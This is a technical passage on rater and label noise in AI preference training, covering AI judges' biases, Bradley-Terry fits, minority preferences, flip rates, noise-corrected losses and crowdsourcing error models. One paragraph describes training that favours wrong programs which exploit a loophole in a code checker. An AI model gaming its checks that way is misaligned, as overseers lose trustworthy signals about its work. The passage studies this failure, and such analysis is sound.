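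The two kinds of reliability can differ widely. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, paid three untrained online workers to rate the creativity of 80 people. In the first task, these people had suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. In the second, they had suggested consequences of imaginary events, such as humans no longer needing sleep. Differences in the raters' severity made up 27% of the variation in scores for the first task and 57% for the second, while the raters' particular reactions to particular people made up only 1% and 3%. The raters largely agreed on who was more creative, even though some gave lower scores overall.

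As a result, reliability on the first task was .65 for ranking people but .47 for judging them against a fixed standard. On the second task it was .52 and .27. Even the ranking figures fell short of the .80 that Hass and colleagues wanted, mainly because each person did better on some questions than on others. With only two questions per task, even ten raters would not have been enough to reach .80.

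Conversely, more questions cannot make up for too few raters if each rater favours particular systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied generalizability theory to AI judges that score chatbots. When a single judge scores every system, extra questions reduce most of the error, but the judge's lasting preference for some systems over others remains. Reliability therefore cannot exceed

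σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system×judge)],

however many questions the developer adds. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, this limit was .798 for a panel of six current judges. It fell to .600 when Anand added three more judges, one of them deliberately weak.

When Anand instead asked judges to compare two systems' answers, the limit rose to .986, so comparisons removed the effect of judges' general severity and almost all of their disagreement about particular systems. But comparisons also made a system win 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A developer can cancel this new bias by showing each pair in both orders.

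### When severity depends on the content

The correction for severity assumes that a rater is equally harsh about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this for nine AI models that rated social media comments for hate speech. They placed the models on a scale built from the judgements of 11,143 people, who answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. In this study, a severe rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they rated comments as hateful more readily.

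But a single severity figure per model hid variation between questions and between targets. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model was significantly more or less severe than its overall figure predicted. The models applied the general label "hate speech" freely but were reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more reluctant to choose more hateful options. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next option fell by almost half. As for targets, all nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, for example, and generally a higher one for comments about gay people.

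When a rater's severity depends on what an answer contains, it is a prompt-and-response bias, so it does not cancel even when the same rater judges both answers.

Severity can also depend on the quality of the work being rated. In a second part of the audit, Sunkavalli had 11 models grade four sets of English essays. On two sets, every model became harsher relative to human graders as the essays improved. The third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Subtracting a constant would not fully correct this kind of error.

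High agreement between raters doesn't rule out these problems. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the five answer options for the question about violence did not work as an ordered scale for the AI models. The threshold for a stronger option was sometimes lower than for a weaker one. The models still agreed well with each other on that question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .758, where 1 means perfect agreement.

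Two groups of raters can still value different things after severity is removed. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet Rasch model to ratings from eight humans and another to ratings from 17 small AI models, all of the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of severity-adjusted quality estimates correlated at only .37. Part of the gap reflected the choice of raters, since the rank correlation was .69 for only the three human experts and the seven largest AI models.

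### Raters who differ in consistency

Some raters choose the better answer more reliably than others. The standard many-facet Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out, and they build on newer versions that drop this assumption. For comparisons, the corresponding change is to give each rater a reliability parameter:

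P(rater u prefers answer i to answer j) = σ(γ_u · (s_i − s_j)).

Here s_i and s_j are the answers' scores, which are the same for all raters, and γ_u is the reliability of rater u. If one answer scores 1 point higher, a rater with γ = 2 picks it 88% of the time and a rater with γ = 0.5 only 62% of the time. A rater can have a low γ because they see the differences between answers as small or because they click carelessly, and γ alone doesn't distinguish the two.

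A standard Bradley-Terry fit gives every rater the same γ. If half the labels come from each of these two raters, the fit estimates a true gap of 1 as 1.11 and a true gap of 3 as 2.28. It still ranks the answers correctly, but it shrinks the larger gap relative to the smaller one, which changes how strongly the policy will favour the better answer.

The standard fit also wastes information because it counts both raters' labels equally. When two answers are nearly equal, the information in a label grows with the square of γ, so one label from the first rater carries as much information as 16 from the second.

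Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, estimate the scores and the reliabilities (γ) together. Their algorithm starts with every score at 0 and every γ at 1. It adjusts the scores to make the observed choices more probable, then does the same for each γ, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Doubling all the scores and halving every γ would produce the same predictions, so a further condition, such as an average γ of 1, has to fix the scale.

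Xie and colleagues prove that, at least with plenty of data, this method gives strictly more precise scores than one that treats raters as equal, provided that raters differ in reliability and the rest of the model is correct. In practice the gain can be modest. They tested it on 12,728 comparisons, made by 624 people, of how hard texts were to read. The best version with individual reliabilities had a rank correlation of .375 with the texts' known reading levels, against .340 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With only about 20 comparisons per person, each estimate of reliability was probably rough.

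The method assumes that all raters are trying to judge the same thing, and Xie and colleagues restrict it to tasks where people differ in expertise, not in what they want. On questions of taste or values, it would tend to treat a minority's steady disagreement as unreliability and give it less weight than an ordinary fit does. The method also requires γ to be positive, so it cannot represent a rater whose labels are reversed. Nor can it represent a rater who mixes up particular categories, for which researchers use a fuller table of errors called a confusion matrix.

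### How pooling treats a minority

Most reward models don't take the rater's identity into account. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such a model learns when its raters want different things. Its example is an AI assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of the assistant's users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. But the information matters a great deal to the few who need the grant.

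Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer that leaves out the grant, by 1 point, and 20% prefer an answer that mentions it, by 10 points. Averaged over all raters, mentioning the grant is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But if each rater just picks the answer they prefer, 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. The Bradley-Terry fit turns that share into a gap of 1.39 in favour of the worse answer. If β is 0.5 and the two answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy leaves out the grant 94% of the time.

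The minority loses because a strong preference and a weak one each produce a single label. As before, noise in the raters' choices can restore some of the lost information. If all of these raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority leaves out the grant only 73% of the time, and the minority almost never does. The overall share of labels for leaving it out drops to 58%, so that answer still wins. The answer with the grant would win only if the majority's preference were much weaker; at 0.1 points, it would get 58% of the labels.

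Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against all the others. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from a simple majority vote. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The result follows because training matches each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing without limit. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the answers with the most actual wins get the highest scores.

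The Borda count can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer had never sampled C, the model would have scored A above B. The learned order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers were in the dataset. Real preference datasets are far too sparse to meet the theorem's conditions, but reward models probably favour features shared by answers that win often in the same way.

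Differences between raters don't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order matches the order of average values if each rater's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, with a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Personal quirks that vary at random may roughly meet this requirement. The grant example doesn't meet it, because the departures are much larger for one answer than for the other and depend on the rater's income.

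Where the requirement fails, more labels don't necessarily help. In the grant example, suppose the minority preferred including the grant by only 2 points instead of 10. Leaving it out would then be better by 0.4 points on average. But if all raters pick the answer they prefer, every label stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

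Ratings record how much people care, and a model trained to predict ratings learns their average. But ratings also bring back the problems of harsh, lenient and central raters, and a 10 from one person need not mean the same as a 10 from another. The average is also not always a better guide than the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

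They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer rather than a single number, so that a wide range signals conflicting labels. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When they trained a separate model on each kind of label, differences between answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in predicted scores. When they trained one model on both kinds, the figure fell to 53%, even though the data did not indicate that raters had followed different instructions.

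Ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested several models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to get around an AI system's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of these pairs. With answers ranked by the low end of the range, another version of the new model did so in 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

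## How much random mislabelling can training absorb?

Occasional labelling mistakes spread evenly across all pairs still leave the better answer ahead, but they weaken the signal, so the developer needs more labels to compensate.

### What flips do to the votes

Let P be the share of votes that answer y1 would get if nobody slipped, and let ε be the chance that a rater records a choice the wrong way round. The recorded votes for y1 are the real ones that survive plus the flipped votes for y2:

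P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε.

If P is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, P′ is 0.68, so the lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18. In general, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so it changes sign only if ε is greater than one half.

A smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. The random error in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so at a flip rate of ε a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to see the same preference equally clearly. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. This formula works for nearly even pairs, but for an 80:20 pair the multiples are 3.8 and 38.5, because a lopsided vote varies less before any labels are flipped.

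| Flip rate | Share preferring y1 | Fitted gap | Labels needed (nearly even pairs) | Clean labels that 100,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 × | 100,000 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 × | 64,000 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 × | 36,000 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 × | 16,000 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 × | 4,000 |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 100 × | 1,000 |

Flips also shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. At a 20% flip rate, an answer that everyone prefers gets only 80% of the recorded votes, so the Bradley-Terry fit cannot put it more than 1.39 points ahead. True gaps of 1, 3 and 5 come out as 0.57, 1.22 and 1.36, so the reward model scores a terrible answer only slightly below a bad one. No single change of β can undo this, because the shrinkage is uneven.

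### Experiments with added noise

Estimated error rates in real preference data are high. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects estimates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers and 15% to 41% for AI judges and reward models. These figures count disagreements with a reference label, so they include differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

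Disagreement between two raters also overstates how often each is wrong. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators on general instructions. If every pair had one right answer and the raters made mistakes independently at the same rate, each would be wrong about 16% of the time, although they disagree 27% of the time.

To measure the effect of noise, Gao and colleagues needed labels they could treat as true. They took them from a "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters. A much smaller language model wrote pairs of answers, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels before training the small model with DPO. They then counted how often the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's, which is the win rate. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for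 Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with three types of noise:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better answer with probability σ(gap/γ), so most mistakes fall on close pairs. A higher γ means more mistakes.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each gold score before comparing them, as an inaccurate reward model might.

Below a 30% noise rate, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The curve may steepen because, as the table above shows, going from 10% to 20% noise removes less than half of the data's remaining value, while going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50% it did slightly worse than the starting model.

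The abstract gives only the steeper figure, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeats it without the caveat that it applies only to very noisy data. Cutting the noise from 20% to 10% gained less than 10 points in these experiments, but a developer who doesn't know about the caveat might expect to gain 30.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of noise at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters but the type doesn't. But none of their types concentrates mistakes on the pairs where the right choice is clearest. The stochastic type still fits the Bradley-Terry model, because it divides every score gap by the same number, γ. To reach 40% noise on the summaries, the researchers set γ to 3.9, which would shrink a gap of 1 to 0.26 without changing the order.

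Reward models are usually measured by how often they rank the better answer first, which can hide most of this damage. Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5. The flip formula predicts both results, because flipping 30% of labels preserves the order of the answers but makes even a unanimous preference look like a 70:30 split.

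Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", which is too generous. Guessing gets half of all pairs right, so if a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would reach 71% of that peak. The lowest result, 79% of peak, may be close to chance.

The loss of confidence matters once the scores are used to train a policy. If β is 0.5 and both answers in the 80:20 pair start out equally likely, the optimal policy under clean labels gives the better answer 16 times as often as the other. With 30% of labels flipped, that ratio falls to 2.7, although the reward model still ranks the pair correctly.

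In robot training, smaller amounts of noise seem to do more harm. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates teachers who compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. Every teacher knows the true reward but departs from perfect judgement in one way. One flips 10% of its labels by mistake. Another chooses inconsistently, following the Bradley-Terry formula. A third gives more weight to the end of a clip. A fourth skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and a fifth calls close pairs a tie.

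Lee and colleagues trained robots on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, using two learning algorithms. Both algorithms often did badly with the mistaken and the inconsistent teachers. Skips and ties did little harm, and on the hard four-legged walking task they worked better than perfect labels. Lee and colleagues draw no conclusion about short-sightedness, but *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested it on other simulated robots. With a very short-sighted teacher, a running robot scored 69% of what it scored when trained on the true reward. More labels wouldn't necessarily fix that, because a short-sighted teacher makes the same misjudgement every time.

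*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) singles out the 10% rate of mistakes in *B-Pref* as especially harmful, whereas Gao and colleagues found only mild losses at the same rate. The results probably differ because robot experiments use few labels, sometimes only 2,000, and the robot's behaviour keeps changing as it learns. At any moment, only some of the labels concern its current behaviour, so fewer are available to average out the mistakes.

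### False positives, false negatives and the index J

A comparison has a single flip rate, but a yes-or-no judgement of one answer can go wrong in two ways. The judge may reject a good answer (a false negative) or accept a bad one (a false positive). This is the normal situation when a program's tests decide whether a model's code is correct. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under certain assumptions one number determines whether training on such judgements succeeds. It is the discrimination index,

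J = true positive rate − false positive rate = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate.

If both kinds of error occur at rate ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which flips shrink a vote.

Their derivation follows the share of bad answers, p, that a model gives to one question while it trains with GRPO. On average, a good answer earns J more reward than a bad one. After GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, σ(p), its average advantage is J/σ(p). The share of bad answers then changes as

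dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. The standard deviation comes from σ(p)² = q(1 − q), where q, the share of answers that get a reward, is the true positive rate minus J·p.

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice for two reasons. First, the model learns by contrasting good answers with bad ones, so it needs both. Second, a change in the model's internal scores barely moves a probability that is already near 0 or 1. Learning is therefore fastest on questions of medium difficulty, and it never starts if the model has no chance of producing a good answer.

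Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is zero, the model drifts at random. If J is negative, bad answers take over, and more training makes the model worse.

As long as J is positive, its size affects only how fast the model learns. Suppose half the answers are bad, and the checker misjudges 20% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. J is then 0.6, and the model learns at 60% of the speed it would with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues describe this as "rate, not fate" and suggest that a J of 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps.

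Their formulas for the late stage of training imply a larger slowdown. The share of bad answers eventually falls as 4/(η²t²) with a perfect checker, but only in proportion to 1/t with false negatives. In the example with 20% errors, getting down to 1% bad answers takes about 3.3 times as long as with a perfect checker, and getting down to 0.1% takes more than 10 times as long. Training still heads toward the same result, but a developer with a limited budget may never get near it.

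Rad and colleagues tested the theory on a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained on about 10,000 Python problems. They used the outcome of each problem's tests as the truth and corrupted it at chosen rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 training steps:

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
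|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is striking, and a model can evidently learn from a checker that rejects 70% of correct programs. The noisy runs were still well behind the clean one when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the endpoint.

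The collapse in the last row is also faster than the theory predicts. A J of −0.1 should push the model more weakly than a J of 0.3, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote answers that exceeded the length limit. The software gave those answers no reward, which would have lowered J further.

False positives did more harm than false negatives in the two rows with a J of 0.3, so the kind of error matters too. When most answers are bad, a checker that never accepts a bad answer gives few rewards, so each reward stands out from the group. At the untrained model's success rate, the equation predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. The advantage is smaller in practice because many groups of eight answers contain no rewards, and the model learns nothing from them.

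### When flips stop being harmless

The result that noise affects only the speed of training holds only without a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues left out of their experiment. They show that with a penalty, as in standard RLHF, the share of bad answers settles between 0 and 1, where the reward and the penalty balance, and that this point depends on J. When the penalty is strong, the improvement over the starting model is roughly proportional to J, so a noisier checker leaves a permanently worse model.

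The model of Rad and colleagues also assumes that each judgement is made anew. In their experiment, the checker made a new random error each time it saw an answer, so errors on the same answer averaged out over training. A fixed set of human comparisons usually has one label per pair, so further passes over the data repeat the same mistakes. A flipped label on a clear pair also changes the reward model most, because the model gave that label a low probability. A flexible reward model can memorise the flipped label.

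Real labelling errors are rarely spread evenly. Flipping the label on a pair of nearly equal answers does little damage. Errors on hard pairs are more dangerous because one answer may be much better in a way that is difficult to see, as when one of two programs has a subtle security flaw. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *RLTHF* that an AI annotator's mistakes cluster on these hard pairs. They matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work by sending mainly those pairs to people.

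A low overall error rate can hide a cluster of errors on hard pairs. Suppose raters mislabel 5% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and one pair in ten is hard. The overall error rate is 10.5%, but on a hard pair that careful raters would split 80:20, the better answer gets only 44% of the votes, and the reward model learns the wrong order.

Flips on the clearest pairs do the most damage. Bukharin and colleagues simulated a teacher who gets exactly those pairs wrong, with about 6%, 12.5% and 25% of all labels flipped. As the share rose, the running robot's return, relative to training on the true reward, fell from 0.94 to 0.84 and then to 0.09. A four-legged robot's fell from 0.88 to 0.75 and then to 0.21. With an inconsistent teacher, whose mistakes fall mostly on close pairs, the running robot's return never fell below 0.79, though the two teachers' flip rates were not matched. The first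 teacher left the clearest pairs with no correct labels, whereas flipping a random 25% of labels would have halved the better option's lead in every pair.

Automatic checkers can fail in the same uneven way, because a gap in a set of tests lets the same wrong program through every time. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct programs and rejects all wrong ones except those that exploit a loophole, which always pass. If one in ten wrong programs exploits the loophole at the start of training, J is 0.8. But these programs are rewarded more often than correct ones, so training favours them, and J falls to −0.1 once all the remaining wrong programs exploit the loophole. Rad and colleagues' equation allows J to change during training, but their experiment kept the error rates fixed.

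### Can a corrected loss undo the noise?

If the developer knows ε, the flip formula runs backwards:

P = (P′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Given a flip rate of 20%, we can correct a recorded share of 0.68 to the true share of 0.8. Several training methods build this correction into the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

Label smoothing, the oldest of them, treats each label as only 1 − ε certain, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident. Unlike the others, it doesn't recover P. If flips have already reduced a share from 0.8 to 0.68, smoothing reduces it further, to 0.61.

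rDPO, a 2024 method, recovers the clean preference on average. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to each label's weight in the training update, where ε is the flip rate. Across right and wrong labels, these additions together cancel the bias. At a 40% flip rate the added weight is 2, whereas without the addition a label's weight never exceeds 1, so the cancellation needs a lot of data.

The newest approach leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. The model still estimates the clean probability p, but training compares the labels with what p would look like after the flips:

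loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive this loss, apart from a constant, for both reward models and DPO, and call the DPO version UDPO. The loss also reduces the influence of labels that contradict a confident prediction. If the model gives an answer a 1% chance of winning and the label says that it won, the gradient with respect to the difference between the two answers' scores has size 0.99 under an ordinary loss and 0.03 under the corrected loss with ε set to 20%. But this also means that a model that starts out confidently wrong hardly responds to correct labels.

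Wang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and on the Reddit summaries, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped on top of whatever errors the data already contained. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the results. The table gives win rates against the starting model, in per cent:

| Method | Dialogue, 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
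| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

The corrected losses clearly help at 40% mislabelling, where UDPO beats plain DPO by 16 and 21 points. But UDPO is hardly better than rDPO at that level, and on the summaries it does worse than Dr. DPO, another loss designed to tolerate noise.

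Some of the benefit also has little to do with undoing flips. On the summaries with no added flips, UDPO gained 14 points over DPO, and so did IPO, which doesn't model flipped labels and is designed only to prevent overfitting. The gains were smaller when Wang and colleagues corrected a separate reward model and used it to pick the best of 20 answers. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate rose from 69.7% to 72.6% on the dialogues and from 69.1% to 77.5% on the summaries.

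All of these corrections depend on the flip rate ε, which often can't be determined from the labels alone. A recorded share of 0.68 fits a true share of 0.68 with no flips, 0.8 with 20% flips or 0.95 with 30%. Wang and colleagues treat the flip rate as a setting to tune, and they prove that setting it too high does no harm. But the proof assumes that every pair has one answer that everyone would prefer if nobody made a mistake. Where people disagree, a model trained with too high a flip rate understates the disagreement. If 68% of raters sincerely prefer one answer, the model learns a share of 80% when the developer assumes a 20% flip rate, and a unanimous preference when the developer assumes 40%.

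Bukharin and colleagues assume only that wrong labels are rare and don't estimate a flip rate. Their method gives each label its own correction term and penalizes the use of that term, which limits how much any one label can affect training. On real data with no added flips, it raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. It marked 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as suspect. But when the simulated teacher got the clearest 25% of pairs wrong, the method raised the running robot's return only from 0.09 to 0.21.

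Another option is to discard doubtful pairs before training. Gao and colleagues found that dropping pairs with close scores helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when this removed more than half the data. Dropping them didn't help against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. Their filter used the gold model's scores, so a developer without a gold model should expect a smaller benefit.

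In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu and colleagues use a small model to estimate the chance that each pair's label is flipped. The estimate is based on the lengths of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the policy's implied scores are. If it exceeds one half, training treats the label as reversed.

They tested the per-pair correction on flips that depended on features of the answers, which can do far more harm than random flips. On one set of dialogues, flipping 10% of the labels this way cut the win rate of a small model trained with DPO from 87% to 34%, but with the correction it was 89%. The correction raised the win rate from 30% to 83% when 20% of the labels were flipped, and from 27% to 79% when 40% were. With an 8-billion-parameter model on a broader dataset, the gains were smaller, from 63% to 65% at 20% flips and from 56% to 69% at 40%.

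These tests favoured the method, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of model that the method fitted. Real mistakes may depend on things that can't be inferred from length and wording, such as whether the rater understood the proof. The guarantee that the estimated flip rates converge also assumes that the policy already predicts the clean preferences correctly. Without that assumption, it's impossible to tell a habitual misjudgement from a real preference using the labels alone.

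## What happens when labels are consistently reversed?

When the only possible labels are "good" and "bad", a rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, as long as someone detects the reversal. Swapping all of the first rater's labels makes 90% of them correct. A rater who is right half the time is useless, because half the labels are still wrong after swapping. Crowdsourcing researchers have long known how to find reversed raters and use their labels, but ordinary preference training uses every label as given.

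### Estimating each worker's errors

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when the patient's true answer is unknown. The method needs several people to judge the same items. It describes each person by a confusion matrix, a table with the chance of each label for each true category. For yes-or-no judgements, two numbers determine the table: α, the share of positive items that the person labels positive, and β, the share of negative items that the person labels negative.

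The algorithm has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each worker's confusion matrix.
3. Estimate every item's label again, using the confusion matrices to decide how much each vote counts and in which direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. If p is the share of positive items and the workers make their mistakes independently, then

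odds that an item is positive = p/(1 − p) × the product, over all workers, of P(worker's label | positive) / P(worker's label | negative).

Suppose half the items are positive, two workers are right 80% of the time and a third is right 10% of the time. On one item, a good worker votes "positive", while the other good worker and the reversed worker vote "negative". The good workers' votes multiply the odds that the item is positive by 4 and by 1/4, so they cancel. The reversed worker says "negative" for 90% of positive items and 10% of negative ones, so this vote multiplies the odds by 9. The item therefore has a 90% chance of being positive, although a majority vote would label it negative.

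The algorithm can identify a reversed worker from the votes alone. For example, if four workers are right 80% of the time and a fifth is right 10% of the time, the majority vote in step 1 gets 83% of the items right, and the fifth worker agrees with it on only 26%. Step 2 therefore estimates that worker's accuracy as well below chance, and step 3 starts to count those votes in reverse. With enough items, the final labels are right 96% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote of the other four workers.

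### Error rates can mislead

Ipeirotis shows in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* how badly we can misjudge a worker by looking only at their error rate. His workers sorted websites into four categories so that advertisers could avoid unsuitable ones. One worker, the chief executive of AdSafe, was strict but consistent. Ipeirotis compares him with a spammer who labels every site suitable for a general audience.

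| True category | Share of sites | Strict worker's label | Spammer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General audience | 85% | 20% general audience, 80% parental guidance | General audience |
| Parental guidance | 5% | Restricted | General audience |
| Restricted | 5% | Restricted | General audience |
| Pornographic | 5% | Pornographic | General audience |

The strict worker mislabels 73% of the sites and the spammer only 15%, so a company that judged them by error rate would keep the spammer. But anyone who knows the strict worker's habits can correct most of his errors. When he labels a site "general audience" or "parental guidance", it is always suitable for a general audience, and when he labels one "pornographic", he is right. Only "restricted" is ambiguous, because half of those sites belong under parental guidance. Guessing in those cases would leave 5% of all sites mislabeled. The spammer's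 errors can't be corrected this way because his labels carry no information about the sites.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turned this idea into a score for yes-or-no judgements:

spammer score = (α + β − 1)².

Since 1 − β is the false positive rate, α + β − 1 is the discrimination index J. Raykar and Yu score workers by J squared, because the sign does not matter once an algorithm can correct it, as Dawid and Skene's can. A worker with α and β both at 0.9 has a J of 0.8, and a worker with both at 0.1 has a J of −0.8, so both score 0.64. A worker with α = 0.3 and β = 0.7 scores 0, because this worker says "positive" 30% of the time whatever the item is. For more than two categories, Raykar and Yu's score measures how much the rows of the confusion matrix differ, since a spammer's rows are all the same.

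In ordinary preference training, the sign of J matters. If raters reverse 90% of their choices when recording them, an answer that deserves 80% of the votes gets 26%, and the reward model scores it below the worse answer. More training on these scores makes the policy worse, as in the code experiment with a J of −0.1.

Researchers have adapted the crowdsourcing approach to comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combine comparisons into a ranking while learning how good each annotator is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to training language models. It estimates a 3×3 confusion matrix for each annotator, covering a preference for either answer and a tie, and uses the results to adjust how strongly each comparison affects training. The approach works best when several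 annotators judge the same pairs. With one label per pair, a developer can only check an annotator against the predictions of a model trained on other annotators.

### The labels don't reveal which side is right

The votes in the five-worker example have a second possible explanation. The four workers who usually agree could be right only 20% of the time, the fifth could be right 90% of the time, and every item's true label could be the opposite of what the algorithm found. This fits the data exactly as well as the original explanation. In the formula, replacing p with 1 − p, each α with 1 − β and each β with 1 − α leaves the probability of every possible set of votes unchanged, so collecting more votes doesn't help distinguish the two explanations.

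The same problem arises with comparisons. Suppose rater u reports a choice the right way round with probability η_u, so that

P(rater u picks y1) = η_u · σ(gap) + (1 − η_u) · σ(−gap).

Negating all the scores and replacing every η_u with 1 − η_u gives identical predictions.

*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) calls the two solutions cooperative and adversarial. Starting from a majority vote normally leads to the cooperative one, which is correct if most raters do better than chance. If three of five equally consistent raters were reversed, the algorithm would start near the adversarial solution and reverse the votes of the other two. Han and colleagues show that requiring every rater to have a positive J forces the cooperative solution. They warn against this when the data mix cooperative and adversarial raters, because the model could then no longer reverse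 anyone's votes. They describe a majority of adversarial raters as an open problem.

A few gold items can show whether the estimated labels are reversed. In the five-worker example, the estimated labels are right either 96% or 4% of the time. If they are right 96% of the time, there is a 99% chance that they will match at least two of three gold items. But this check works only for the kind of item it covers. Raters who are reliable on grammar but reverse their labels on medicine would pass a test on grammar.

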